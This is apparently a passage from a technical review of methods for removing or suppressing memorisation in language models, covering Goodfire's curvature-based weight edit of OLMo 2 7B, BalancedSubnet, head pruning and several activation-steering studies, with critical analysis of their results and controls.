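Rank reduction deletes parts of a weight matrix because they are small, whether or not they relate to memorised text. A more direct criterion is how many training examples depend on each part. In *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* (2025), Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes an edit that uses this criterion.

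The article links the work to AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's suggestion that AI agents might do better with less stored knowledge. He wants to keep only a "cognitive core". The results partly support this idea. After the edit, OLMo 2 7B recited almost none of the test passages, and its logical reasoning was about as good as before, but no better. It also got much worse at arithmetic and at recalling rare facts.

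### Sharp for one example, flat on average

If the weights start at a minimum of the loss and move a distance $\delta$ in a direction with curvature $c$, the loss rises by about $\tfrac12 c\,\delta^2$.

If a model has memorised a passage exactly, even a small change to the relevant weights can spoil its recall, so the error on that passage has high curvature. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy used curvature to measure memorisation. They averaged the curvature around each training example over the course of training and found that this average agreed well with existing memorisation scores for popular image datasets.

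A direction in the weights used for memorisation can be sharper than a shared one for a single example, but flatter when curvature is averaged over many examples. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 20 for one memorised example and 0 for the other 99, so its average curvature is 0.2. A second direction belongs to a mechanism that all 100 examples use, and has a curvature of 1 for each. The first direction is 20 times as sharp as the second for the memorised example, but only a fifth as sharp on average. Moving the weights by 0.1 in the first direction raises the error on the memorised example by 0.1, which raises the average error by 0.001. The same move in the second direction raises the average error by 0.005.

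Different memorised examples also tend to use different directions, so these directions have low curvature when averaged over many examples. Goodfire's researchers therefore expected the directions with low average curvature to contain most of the memorised material. These directions should also contain anything else the model rarely uses.

### Finding and deleting the flat directions

Computing the curvature of a whole matrix is impractical because it requires a number for every pair of weights. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million weights, and so about 280 trillion pairs. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates these numbers using two much smaller matrices, which hold about 34 million numbers in total.

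The method relies on the way gradients pass through a layer. Let $a$ be the activations that enter the matrix for one token, and $g$ the gradient of the error with respect to the matrix's output. The exact calculation would average the products of $gg^{\top}$ and $aa^{\top}$ over many tokens. K-FAC averages the two separately and then multiplies them:

$$F_W\approx G\otimes A,\qquad G=\mathbb E[gg^{\top}],\quad A=\mathbb E[aa^{\top}].$$

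Here $F_W$ is the Fisher information, which is used to measure curvature, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of $G$ by every entry of $A$. The approximation leaves out any dependence between the activations entering the matrix and the gradients returning to its output.

The edit then has four steps:

1. Run a random sample of training text through the model and record $a$ and $g$. To compute the gradients, draw each next token from the model's own predictions instead of using the real one.
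2. Compute $A$ and $G$, and find the eigenvectors of each. These are perpendicular directions, and each has an eigenvalue that measures how strong the activations or gradients are along it.
3. Pair every direction $u_i$ of $G$ with every direction $v_j$ of $A$. Each pair defines one component of the weight matrix, with size $u_i^{\top}Wv_j$. Its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues.
4. Rank the components by curvature, keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

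The threshold is a share of the curvature, not of the weights. If $G$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and $A$ has eigenvalues 3 and 1, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. A 60% threshold keeps only the first component, and an 80% threshold keeps the first two.

A component's size doesn't affect its place in the ranking. If the four components had sizes 0.5, 2, 1 and 3, a 60% threshold would keep the component of size 0.5 and delete the one of size 3. Rank reduction, which is based only on the weights, would keep nearly all of the component of size 3.

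### How much recitation stopped

Goodfire's researchers collected 1,000 passages that OLMo 2 7B had memorised from its training data. They used half to choose which layers to edit and how strongly, and tested the edit on the other half. They also tested it on 512 historical quotations that they hadn't used to make these choices. The best setting kept 60% of the curvature in the two input matrices of feed-forward layers 23, 24 and 25 (the model has 32 layers). The researchers needed examples of memorised text to choose the settings, though not to make the edit itself.

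The comparison methods were rank reduction in layer 21 and BalancedSubnet, which trains on the passages it has to remove. In the table, a near match is a continuation that differs from the real one in at most a quarter of its tokens.

| Version of OLMo 2 7B | Training passages, exact | Training passages, near match | Quotations, exact | Quotations, near match | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
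| Unedited | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 8.8% | 16.1% | 23.8% | 22.84 |
| Rank reduction | 3.0% | 6.8% | 17.5% | 30.4% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 11.0% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 23.59 |

The test for quotations is less strict than the test for training passages, which may be why the quotations look harder to suppress. A quotation counts as recited if the model gets its last eight tokens right, whereas a training passage requires at least 48. A model with a 93% chance of getting each token right would complete 48 tokens without an error only about 3% of the time. To complete eight tokens 16% of the time, it would need only about an 80% chance per token. These figures are rough because errors in real text are not independent, but the edit could have damaged recall of the quotations at least as much as recall of the training passages.

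The curvature edit has only a small advantage over rank reduction here. The difference between 16.1% and 17.5% is about seven of the 512 quotations, which could be chance, and rank reduction did slightly better on perplexity. In the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the curvature edit was clearly better, with 27.7% of the quotations left, compared with 39.6% for rank reduction.

The edited model usually continued a memorised opening with fluent but different text. Given the opening of an Emily Dickinson poem about a heaven she can't reach, it invented further lines in a similar style. It could still recite some well-known texts, including the start of the preamble to the US Constitution.

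The edit also left more of the passages in the weights than the exact-match figures suggest. When the researchers prompted the model from different positions, the longest match with the real text rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens on average. They expect some of the passages to resurface after further training.

### A method that needs a list

*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) introduced BalancedSubnet and compared 17 ways of reducing memorisation. BalancedSubnet needs a set of passages to forget and a set of ordinary text to preserve. It gives each weight an on-off switch, then trains the switches, with the weights fixed, to produce high error on the passages and low error on the ordinary text. Finally, it deletes the weights whose switches are off.

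A version of BalancedSubnet without the second requirement raised a small language model's perplexity from 56.9 to 60.4, while the full method raised it only to 57.2. The model had memorised altered passages, and both versions removed all of them.

Sakarvadia and colleagues also tested whether removing noisy memorisation improves generalisation. They trained small transformers on sequences in which each number is found by multiplying the previous one by a constant, adding a second constant, and taking the remainder after division by a third. In a few training sequences, they changed some of the numbers by 1. The model reproduced 34.7% of these corrupted sequences and was 97.0% accurate on new ones. BalancedSubnet cut the reproduction rate to 0.06%, but accuracy on new sequences fell slightly, to 96.1%. None of the 11 methods that delete weights or neurons after training raised that accuracy.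 There was little room for improvement, as in the addition models of *Reason to Rote*, so the memorised errors had probably not been hiding much ability.

BalancedSubnet's weakness in OLMo 2 was that it learned to forget particular passages. It left 60% of the quotations intact. When prompted with the openings of many passages that BalancedSubnet did suppress, the edited model repeated the word "measure". Training a model to raise its error has no natural stopping point, so the model can meet that objective by writing nonsense.

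### Recitation breaks easily

One wrong token can make the rest of a recitation diverge from the original text, so an edit to the weights can stop exact recitation without deleting the stored passage.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, stopped most recitation by editing attention layers instead of feed-forward layers. They trained on-off switches for attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, to turn off as many heads as possible without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. They used no memorised passages to choose the heads. After the method removed 396 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia 2.8B, the model could recite only 2,875 of 20,000 memorised passages, measured on 32-token continuations. Perplexity on other Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 7.56 to 7.32.

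Removing the same number of heads at random stopped nearly four-fifths of recitation, leaving 4,326 passages, but it raised perplexity to 18.30. Choosing the heads carefully therefore mattered much more for preserving the model than for stopping recitation. The small improvement in perplexity after removing the selected heads may come from adapting the model to Wikipedia, since the switches were trained on similar text. The tests did not cover facts or arithmetic.

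In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed memorised passages through the training of Pythia models and found that the lower layers were the most involved. They removed memorisation by changing a small set of influential parameters. Goodfire's edit, by contrast, worked best about three-quarters of the way up OLMo 2. These results are compatible, because recitation probably needs a chain of steps across many layers, and breaking any one of them is enough to stop it.

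### What the edited model could still do

Goodfire's researchers ran the edited OLMo 2 7B on a range of standard tests and compared the scores with those of the unedited model. It kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on open-book questions, which come with a text that contains the answer. It kept 74% to 86% on closed-book questions, which it has to answer from memory, and only 66% to 74% on mathematics. Some of the underlying scores are as follows:

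| Test | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (27 tasks, mostly reasoning) | 49.9% | 47.5% | 46.3% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 86.3% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| TriviaQA with an article | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| TriviaQA from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
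| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 23.4% | 15.8% | 22.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, computer science | 26.1% | 26.3% | 25.1% |

The edited model could partly make up for its lost knowledge by reading. It scored 7 points higher on TriviaQA with an article than without one, whereas the unedited model scored slightly higher without an article.

Giving the edited model's score as a percentage of the original understates some losses, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. On the mathematics questions, the unedited model scored 13.4 points above that level and the edited model scored 5.8 points above it, less than half the original margin.

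The 106% for reasoning comes from one of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, evaluating Boolean expressions, where the score rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. The edited model improved on five of the tasks, scored the same on four and got worse on 18. It gained 4.4 points on puzzles about ordering three objects, but gained nothing with five objects and lost 2.4 points with seven. Two of the other gains were on tasks where the unedited model was barely better than guessing. A general improvement in reasoning would not produce such a mixed pattern, so the gains are probably mostly due to chance.

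The researchers' example of improved reasoning is also weak. The task was to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", which is false. Both versions of the model first wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as true. The unedited model then combined this with the last "False" using "or" and answered true. The edited model used "and" instead, so it reached the right answer, false, despite the earlier mistake.

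Across 26 kinds of fact, removing the weights used for recitation generally reduced accuracy most on the rarer kinds, which fits Feldman's theory. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries and the lead singers of bands hardly changed. However, the researchers ordered the kinds of fact by a measure from an earlier OLMo model that only roughly follows frequency.

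Goodfire's result looks like the opposite of what Sharma and colleagues found with LASER, which helped most with rare facts. But Sharma and colleagues searched for edits that improved answers to factual questions, while Goodfire's researchers searched for edits that stopped recitation. Some components of a late layer may override rare facts, while others may store them.

The deleted directions were more active on the tasks that suffered. Memorised passages activated the flatter half of the components about 1.6 times as strongly as OpenBookQA questions did, after adjusting for layer and direction. Simple sums also activated those components more strongly than ordinary text did. General damage to the model would not explain why the losses match the activations, or why BalancedSubnet kept 90% of the GSM8K score at a slightly higher perplexity.

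These losses also matter for model editing. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC to restrict edits to low-curvature directions, where they should do little harm to existing abilities. If these directions also carry rare facts and exact arithmetic, an edit could damage both while scores on common tasks stay the same.

### A clear gain with wrong labels

The same method improved a vision transformer, an image model that processes pieces of a picture much as a language model processes tokens. Goodfire's researchers trained it on photographs, 10% of which were randomly mislabelled, then edited its first and last feed-forward layers, keeping 75% of the curvature.

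| Version | Gives the false training label | Gives the true label for mislabelled pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Rank reduction | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Curvature edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

After the curvature edit, the model gave the true label for about two-thirds of the mislabelled pictures, close to its accuracy on new pictures. It must therefore have kept most of the information it needed for the right answers while it was giving the wrong ones before the edit, as masking requires.

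Rank reduction removed just as much memorisation but raised accuracy on new pictures by only 0.8 points. The gain therefore requires keeping the general features intact as well as forgetting the false labels. Selecting by curvature seems to preserve those features better than selecting by size.

The edit closed a little under half of the gap to the same kind of model trained on correct labels, which reached 77.2%. The researchers report another figure for the unedited model, 68.7%, and using that figure the edit closed about a third of the gap. No edit could be expected to close all of it, because the model trained on correct labels had also learned from the correct labels of the other 10% of the pictures.

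Stronger weight decay during training made mislabelled and correctly labelled pictures easier to separate, because they used more distinct parts of the curvature spectrum. This separation jumped at about the strength used in the main experiment. The same edit might therefore work less well on a model trained with a different weight decay.

### When cutting helps

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) followed up these results in models small enough for the curvature of each layer to be calculated exactly (*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*). They trained an image network on CIFAR-10, then kept only its sharpest directions, one layer at a time.

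In one version, the researchers added 500 images of pure noise with random labels. When they kept about 45 directions in the first layer, the network was nearly as accurate as before on real pictures but gave under 30% of the noise images the labels it had learned for them. No cut in the last layer separated accuracy on real pictures from recall of the noise labels. In another version, 10% of the real pictures had wrong labels, and the results depended heavily on which pictures were used to measure curvature. When only correctly labelled pictures were used, the sharpest directions across the whole network mostly supported the real task rather than recall of the wrong labels. When the sample included mislabelled pictures, this separation broke down, although some single layers still showed it.

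The average-curvature argument also explains only part of the result. It works for the noise images, because real pictures dominated the sharp directions and noise images dominated the flat ones. But mislabelled pictures contributed about the same share to both. They look like any other picture, so they probably use many of the same features, and only the link to the wrong label is unusual.

For some pictures, Bernstein and colleagues deleted only the directions to which that one picture was most sensitive. The network then gave mislabelled pictures their true label more often than the false one, and its accuracy on other pictures hardly changed. Deleting nine directions for a picture, for example, lowered accuracy on new pictures from 73.4% to 72.3%. This tests masking more directly than a cut through a whole layer, because it weakens one memory and shows what the network outputs instead.

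They also found a gain in a transformer trained to infer a hidden linear rule, $y=w\cdot x$, from pairs of inputs and outputs in each prompt and apply it to a new input. The training prompts used only a limited set of rules $w$. Early in training, the model also learned to handle rules outside this set, but it later memorised the set and got worse at new rules.

Keeping only the sharpest directions of the feed-forward layer in the second of the three blocks partly reversed this. The model did worse on the memorised rules but better on new ones. It closed about half the gap to its best earlier checkpoint, so stopping training earlier would still have given a better model. The same cut in the attention layer made performance worse on both kinds of rules. The researchers had measured the ability before it faded, so they could tell that the edit was restoring an earlier ability.

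A simple linear model shows when such a cut should pay off. Each of $n$ training examples has $r$ useful features and $d$ random ones, which Bernstein and colleagues call a barcode because they identify the example but have no relation to the answer. Some training answers are wrong. Fitting them puts weight on the barcodes, and deleting that weight after training lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

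$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-r-d-1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the noise in the answers. With 1,000 examples, 10 useful features and 100 barcode features, the saving is about 11% of the noise variance. With 10,000 examples it is only about 1%.

The formula assumes that the edit can tell the two kinds of feature apart. In practice, an edit has to rank directions by how strong they are in the data, and a useful feature gets mixed up with the barcodes if its variance is below

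$$1+\sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}},$$

or about 1.32 in the first example. Deleting weak directions then removes useful information along with the noise. When few answers are wrong, the best choice is to keep everything. When many are wrong, an intermediate cut gives the lowest error.

This helps to explain why the gain was clear in the image model and slight at best in OLMo 2. Every false label in the image experiment contradicted a pattern the network had learned from other pictures, so removing the memorised label left a better answer. The passages OLMo 2 recited were mostly accurate copies of real text. They didn't give wrong answers in the reasoning tests, so removing them could hardly correct any. Natural text also contains a huge number of weak but useful associations, such as the names of chief executives, which in this model would be the useful features that mix with the barcodes. The transformer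 that had memorised linear rules did improve, because its memorised solution had displaced a better one, so the difference does not come simply from the architecture.

### Memorised sums or a small calculator?

Arithmetic was the most surprising loss, because addition follows a general rule. In one GSM8K test problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model worked out 80 and 160 correctly, in the same words as the unedited one, and set up the final sum as 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score on counting objects also fell, from 62.4% to 39.6%, while scores on most reasoning tasks without numbers changed by only a few points.

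Goodfire's researchers consider two explanations for the loss of arithmetic. The model may have memorised individual sums, which the edit removed along with memorised passages. Or it may calculate them with a general but precise mechanism that few training texts require, so the mechanism's average curvature is low.

A model with 7 billion parameters could easily store the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, so storage space does not rule out the first explanation. But a model that only stored sums would be unable to do most longer additions, and other research has found mechanisms that cover many sums at once.

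*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes these mechanisms as a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to a particular range or pattern of numbers and raise the scores of matching answers. For example, one neuron in a late layer raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005". Each heuristic is too crude to determine the answer alone, but many together can. These heuristics are more general than memorised sums but less general than the procedure children learn at school.

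In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a more orderly mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B. The model uses 28 neurons in feed-forward layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, for addition. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains that different groups of these neurons compute the sum's remainder for different divisors. For 6 + 8, they compute a remainder of 0 for division by 2, and of 4 for division by 5 and by 10. Combined with the remainders for larger divisors, such as 100, these identify the sum as 14.

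The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours. To answer which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then turns 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, which made the model answer "February" whatever the question was. A table of memorised sums would not usually work for months as well. They also took activations from questions about months that the model had answered wrongly and copied them into addition prompts. The model then produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so in those cases it had added the numbers correctly but failed to convert the result into a month.

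This favours the second explanation, though the neurons may not account for all of the model's addition, because the researchers had to make the signals ten times as strong as normal to control its answers through the remainders. A general mechanism found in one model can be absent from another. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that, in a version of Llama 3.2 1B trained further on arithmetic, probes could find the last digit of each number but hardly any trace of the last digit of the sum. The model's accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits than those in its training.

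If OLMo 2 7B does addition in roughly the same layers as Llama 3.1 8B, which also has 32 layers, it would compute the sum before the edited layers. The edit would then have damaged the step that turns the sum into digits, and the ability to add would be intact but hidden. Researchers could check this by looking for the correct total in the activations at layer 22 when the edited model answers 220.

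Measuring curvature on text with more arithmetic would help to show whether sums rely on a shared direction or each has its own. Suppose a shared direction has a curvature of 20 on arithmetic and zero on other text. If arithmetic makes up 1% of the sample, the average curvature is 0.2, and the edit might delete the direction. If arithmetic makes up 10%, the average is 2, and the edit would probably keep it. But if each sum had its own direction, each would still be rare in the new sample, and the edit would still delete them. If the edit preserved arithmetic after this change, that would therefore be good evidence for shared machinery, and it would also avoid the original edit's largest loss.

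## Can memorisation be suppressed while the model is running?

Goodfire's permanent edit to the weights reduced OLMo 2's arithmetic ability as well as its recitation of memorised passages. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and alters the activations while the model processes a prompt. A user can switch it off, vary its strength or apply it only to certain tokens, so it could weaken recall only where recall misleads the model. Some steering methods raise accuracy on new problems, which might reveal hidden abilities, while others only reduce recitation and roughly preserve other scores, which reveals little about such abilities.

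### Pushing activations in a chosen direction

The usual recipe needs two sets of prompts, such as questions that require reasoning and questions that require recall. The researcher runs both through the model, records the activations $h(x)$ at one layer for the last token of each prompt, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$r=\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in\text{reasoning}}h(x)\;-\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in\text{recall}}h(x).$$

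Steering then adds a multiple of this direction while the model runs:

$$h'=h+\alpha r.$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the activations towards those typical of reasoning questions, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes them towards those typical of recall. A related edit, ablation, removes the activations' component along $r$.

Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (3, 1) on reasoning questions and (1, 1) on recall questions. Then $r$ is (2, 0). For a question with activations (1.5, 2), steering with $\alpha=0.5$ gives (2.5, 2), and ablation gives (0, 2). The calculation doesn't show what the first activation represents. If all the reasoning questions were sums and all the recall questions were about history, it might only indicate that a question contains digits.

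### One direction for reasoning and recall

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the base versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. They had GPT-4o score each MMLU-Pro question from 0 to 1 for how much reasoning it needs, and counted questions above 0.5 as reasoning. They also counted GSM8K and its multilingual version as reasoning, and PopQA and the humanities part of a Chinese exam as recall.

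In the middle layers, the direction separated the two groups across subjects and languages. In Llama 3, a question's position along the direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's score. The researchers then steered towards reasoning on reasoning questions and towards recall on recall questions, tuning the strength on validation questions. The table shows accuracy before and after steering on four of the six test sets.

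| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, recall | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2% → 33.5% | 49.0% → 53.1% | 41.1% → 48.3% | 33.4% → 35.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2% → 44.7% | 61.9% → 63.5% | 37.5% → 50.1% | 29.2% → 30.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8% → 21.7% | 35.1% → 36.2% | 37.8% → 43.6% | 30.1% → 30.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3% → 16.5% | 11.5% → 12.3% | 19.4% → 25.0% | 19.2% → 20.1% |

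The gains in the last two columns come from strengthening recall. For example, one question was how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times as high. Llama 3 initially reasoned, wrongly, that the wave would travel at a quarter of the speed. When steered towards recall, it correctly answered that the speed stays the same. These results therefore don't support suppressing memory in general.

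The most relevant evidence on hidden ability comes from GSM-Symbolic, a set of 5,000 problems made by changing the numbers and other details in 100 GSM8K problems. Stored answers to the original problems don't solve the new ones. Steering towards reasoning raised the accuracy of all four models on GSM-Symbolic, and steering away from reasoning lowered accuracy more than it did on the original GSM8K. Hong and colleagues conclude that the direction strengthens reasoning that generalises.

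The low starting scores make this conclusion less secure. OLMo 2 7B solved 11.5% of the GSM8K problems before steering, but Goodfire's researchers measured 67.5% for the unedited model. Something in the set-up must have kept it from showing most of its ability. The 200-token limit on answers, for example, may have cut some short. Steering could then raise a score by making answers more concise or better formatted.

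Hong and colleagues also selected 184 questions that Llama 3 had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction contradicted GPT-4o's label. Steering the model's activations to the other side on these questions raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. But accuracy could only rise because every original answer was wrong, and guessing again would get about 10% right. They report no comparison with steering along a random direction of the same length.

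### Memorisation or type of question?

GPT-4o scored MMLU-Pro questions under instructions to add 0.5 if a question contained numerical values and 0.3 for each calculation step, so a question with one number and one step would already score 0.8. The instructions also placed inference from humanities knowledge at the recall end of the scale. Their sample legal question scored only 0.35, despite being described as requiring multi-step reasoning. A direction built from these groups could easily track whether a question involves calculation. The high correlation with GPT-4o's score doesn't rule this out, because the score itself depends on numbers.

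Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested how much of such a separation could come from the wording of the questions, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, a single direction sorted the two groups with 99.75% accuracy, matching a probe that used all 1,024 activations. But a classifier based only on which words each question contained reached 96.0%. The two groups were so different that almost any measure of subject or style would separate them.

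Nabi mainly asked whether the direction survives further training, and compared the model with a public version that had undergone reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on GSM8K. A direction newly fitted to that version still separated the groups almost perfectly, but it differed from the old one. The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular, averaged 0.45 across layers and fell to 0.17 in one layer. At 0.45, a push of length 1 along the old direction moves the activations by only 0.45 along the new one and by 0.89 perpendicular to it.

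Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so the old direction kept some of its meaning. Nabi also didn't train the second model, and other differences in its training may have contributed. Even so, anyone who steers a model should recompute the direction after further training. Nabi did no steering, so the experiment can't show whether the old direction would still have improved answers.

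*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) used Hong and colleagues' steering method on questions about idioms. Steering towards memorisation often helped slightly more than steering towards reasoning. If steering in either direction can help, the gain may not come from shifting the balance between memorisation and reasoning.

Steering can also improve a model's mathematics when the steering direction is not derived from a contrast with memory. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering directions for mathematical reasoning, one layer at a time, and those in the middle layers often gave strong improvements. Hong and colleagues' direction may likewise help a model lay out its calculations better, whether or not memorised material had been interfering.

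*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) uses better controls to study a related choice, between a claim in the prompt and a remembered fact. The steering direction comes from matched prompts that differ in the authority behind the claim but have the same correct answer. The researchers repeat each intervention with a random direction of equal length, and they measure the effect on all twelve possible answers to check that steering doesn't just favour one of them.

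### Dynamic Mode Steering

A fixed push affects every prompt equally, including those on which the model already reasons well. Zhang (2025), in *Generalization or Memorization*, proposes Dynamic Mode Steering, which scales the push by a probe's estimate $m$, between 0 and 1, that the model is relying on memory:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,m\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Here $v$ is again a difference between two averages. To choose the layer, Zhang copied activations from a correctly reasoned answer into a run that was producing a memorised misconception, and looked for the layer where this corrected the output. It was layer 22 in Llama 3 8B and layer 55 in the 70B version.

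| Test | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.1% → 68.3% | 81.5% → 86.7% |
| HellaSwag (choose the most plausible ending) | 85.3% → 87.5% | 92.4% → 94.2% |
| TruthfulQA (avoid common misconceptions) | 55.4% → 61.8% | 68.9% → 74.3% |

The gains on TruthfulQA look like masking. When asked about cracking one's knuckles, the unsteered model repeated the widespread myth that it causes arthritis, while the steered model answered that there was no evidence of a link. If steering works as intended, it has weakened a false association and brought out knowledge the model already had.

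However, the probe's training examples of "generalisation" were GSM8K problems and its examples of "memorisation" were TruthfulQA questions, so it could tell them apart by detecting school mathematics. These datasets are also two of the three benchmarks in the table. TruthfulQA was published without a separate training set, so unless Zhang split it, some test questions may have been used to compute the direction.

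The gain of 5 to 6 points in accuracy on GSM8K is hard to reconcile with the design, because a good probe would give those problems an $m$ near 0 and steering would then do almost nothing. Either the probe often classified mathematics problems as memorisation, or something else improved the answers. In Zhang's example, the steered model's output begins with a statement that it will work step by step, and it avoids an error that the comparison method made in doubling a number. That error did not involve a memorised answer. Zhang varied the layer and the strength but reported no test with a random direction or a constant $m$, either of which would help to explain the gain.

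### The same question, remembered or worked out

Researchers can rule out differences between types of question by comparing a model's recall and reasoning on nearly identical inputs. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, did this by teaching models wrong associations. They trained models to add four numbers, but whenever the last two were one of ten chosen pairs, such as 91 and 497, the training answer was a meaningless code. In a second task, the text implied that Vicky's colour was crimson, but training had linked the name Vicky with another colour, such as red.

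They stopped training at a point where the models sometimes gave the planted answer and sometimes the right one. They then looked for inputs where a trivial change, such as swapping the first two numbers in a sum, switched the model between the two. Both inputs in such a pair have the same subject and ask the same kind of question, so the difference in activations can't come from either of these. The researchers selected the individual activations that best predicted which answer the model would give, and shifted them towards the values associated with correct answers.

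This table shows the results for inputs on which the models had been giving the planted answer. GPT-2 was trained from scratch, while Llama 3.2 3B was already pretrained and had a small set of trainable weights added.

| Model and task | Correct answer | Planted answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, colours | 83.7% | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2, sums | 70.3% | 28.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, colours | 65.9% | 19.5% | 14.6% |
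| Llama 3.2 3B, sums | 92.3% | 0% | 7.7% |

The test sums combined the chosen pairs with new numbers, so the models could not have stored the right totals. This result is better evidence of masking than the benchmark gains, because the correct answer replaces a known wrong one. However, the researchers had planted the associations themselves, and the models were already close to switching. Huang and colleagues don't report whether the same intervention would spoil answers that were already right, so its effect on overall accuracy is unknown.

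Their random control is weaker than it looks. Shifting randomly chosen activations never produced the correct or the planted answer. But the sizes of those random shifts ranged up to the largest shift in the real intervention, so they were probably bigger than most of the real ones and broke the model. A fairer control would make each random shift the same size as the corresponding real one.

The experiments also did not find one set of activations that works for all tasks. Activations chosen on the sums corrected 65.9% of the colour answers in Llama, but those chosen on the colour task corrected only 15.4% of the sums.

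### Almost any strong push stops recitation

The steering direction may hardly matter for recitation. Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, asked Gemma 2 9B for the opening lines of 40 well-known books while steering it in randomly chosen directions. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics or styles. Each of the 100 runs used one of about 131,000 features in one of three layers, with a strength between −100 and 100.

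Recitation fell sharply once the strength passed 50 in either direction, and no particular feature stood out. The model stopped reciting *Harry Potter* when pushed towards San Francisco, cats or Shakespeare. Suri and colleagues conclude that any strong enough disturbance stops recitation. Similarly, removing random attention heads stopped most recitation in Pythia. Stopping recitation therefore doesn't necessarily show where the memory is.

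The model also wrote less well. Steering raised its perplexity to 1.9 times the normal level on average. A standard score for its paraphrases fell from 33.6 to 21.9 with steering in the latest of the three layers, and to 13.9 with steering in the earliest. Steering in the latest layer left scores on reasoning tasks, such as date calculations, close to normal. The method only reduces recitation, and nothing in the results suggests a hidden ability.

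### Acting on some tokens only

Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *GSS*, try to limit such damage with Gated Subspace Steering, which intervenes only at tokens where the model seems to be reciting. To find those tokens, they compare a fine-tuned model with a reference model, typically the same model before fine-tuning:

$$\omega_t=\log p_{\text{tuned}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

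A token counts as memorised if $\omega_t$ is positive, which means that the tuned model gives the real token a higher probability. In a version of Qwen3 fine-tuned on GSM8K, only 18.7% of tokens had a value above the mean, so a minority with large values accounted for much of the signal. Runs of memorised tokens averaged 1.64 tokens, and 60.8% were a single token long.

The large values suggest that memorisation is sparse, but the short runs are weaker evidence. If each token independently had a 39% chance of a positive value, 61% of runs would be one token long and the average length would be 1.64, almost exactly as observed. The runs could therefore reflect noise in the measure. A positive value can also mean that the model has learned the usual format of a solution rather than memorised a particular example.

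The method uses one direction, $u$, to detect memorisation and another, $v$, to correct it:

$$h'=\begin{cases}h-(u\cdot h)\,v & \text{if } |u\cdot h|>\varepsilon,\\ h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a threshold $\varepsilon$ of 1, a token with $u\cdot h=0.3$ passes unchanged, while one with $u\cdot h=2.4$ has $2.4v$ subtracted. The main experiments used a value of $\varepsilon$ that only 5% of tokens in ordinary validation text exceeded. The method can also use several pairs of directions at once.

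To find a pair, Zhang and colleagues solve

$$\max_{u,v}\;u^{\top}Mv\quad\text{subject to}\quad u^{\top}\Sigma u\le\delta,\;\lVert v\rVert=1.$$

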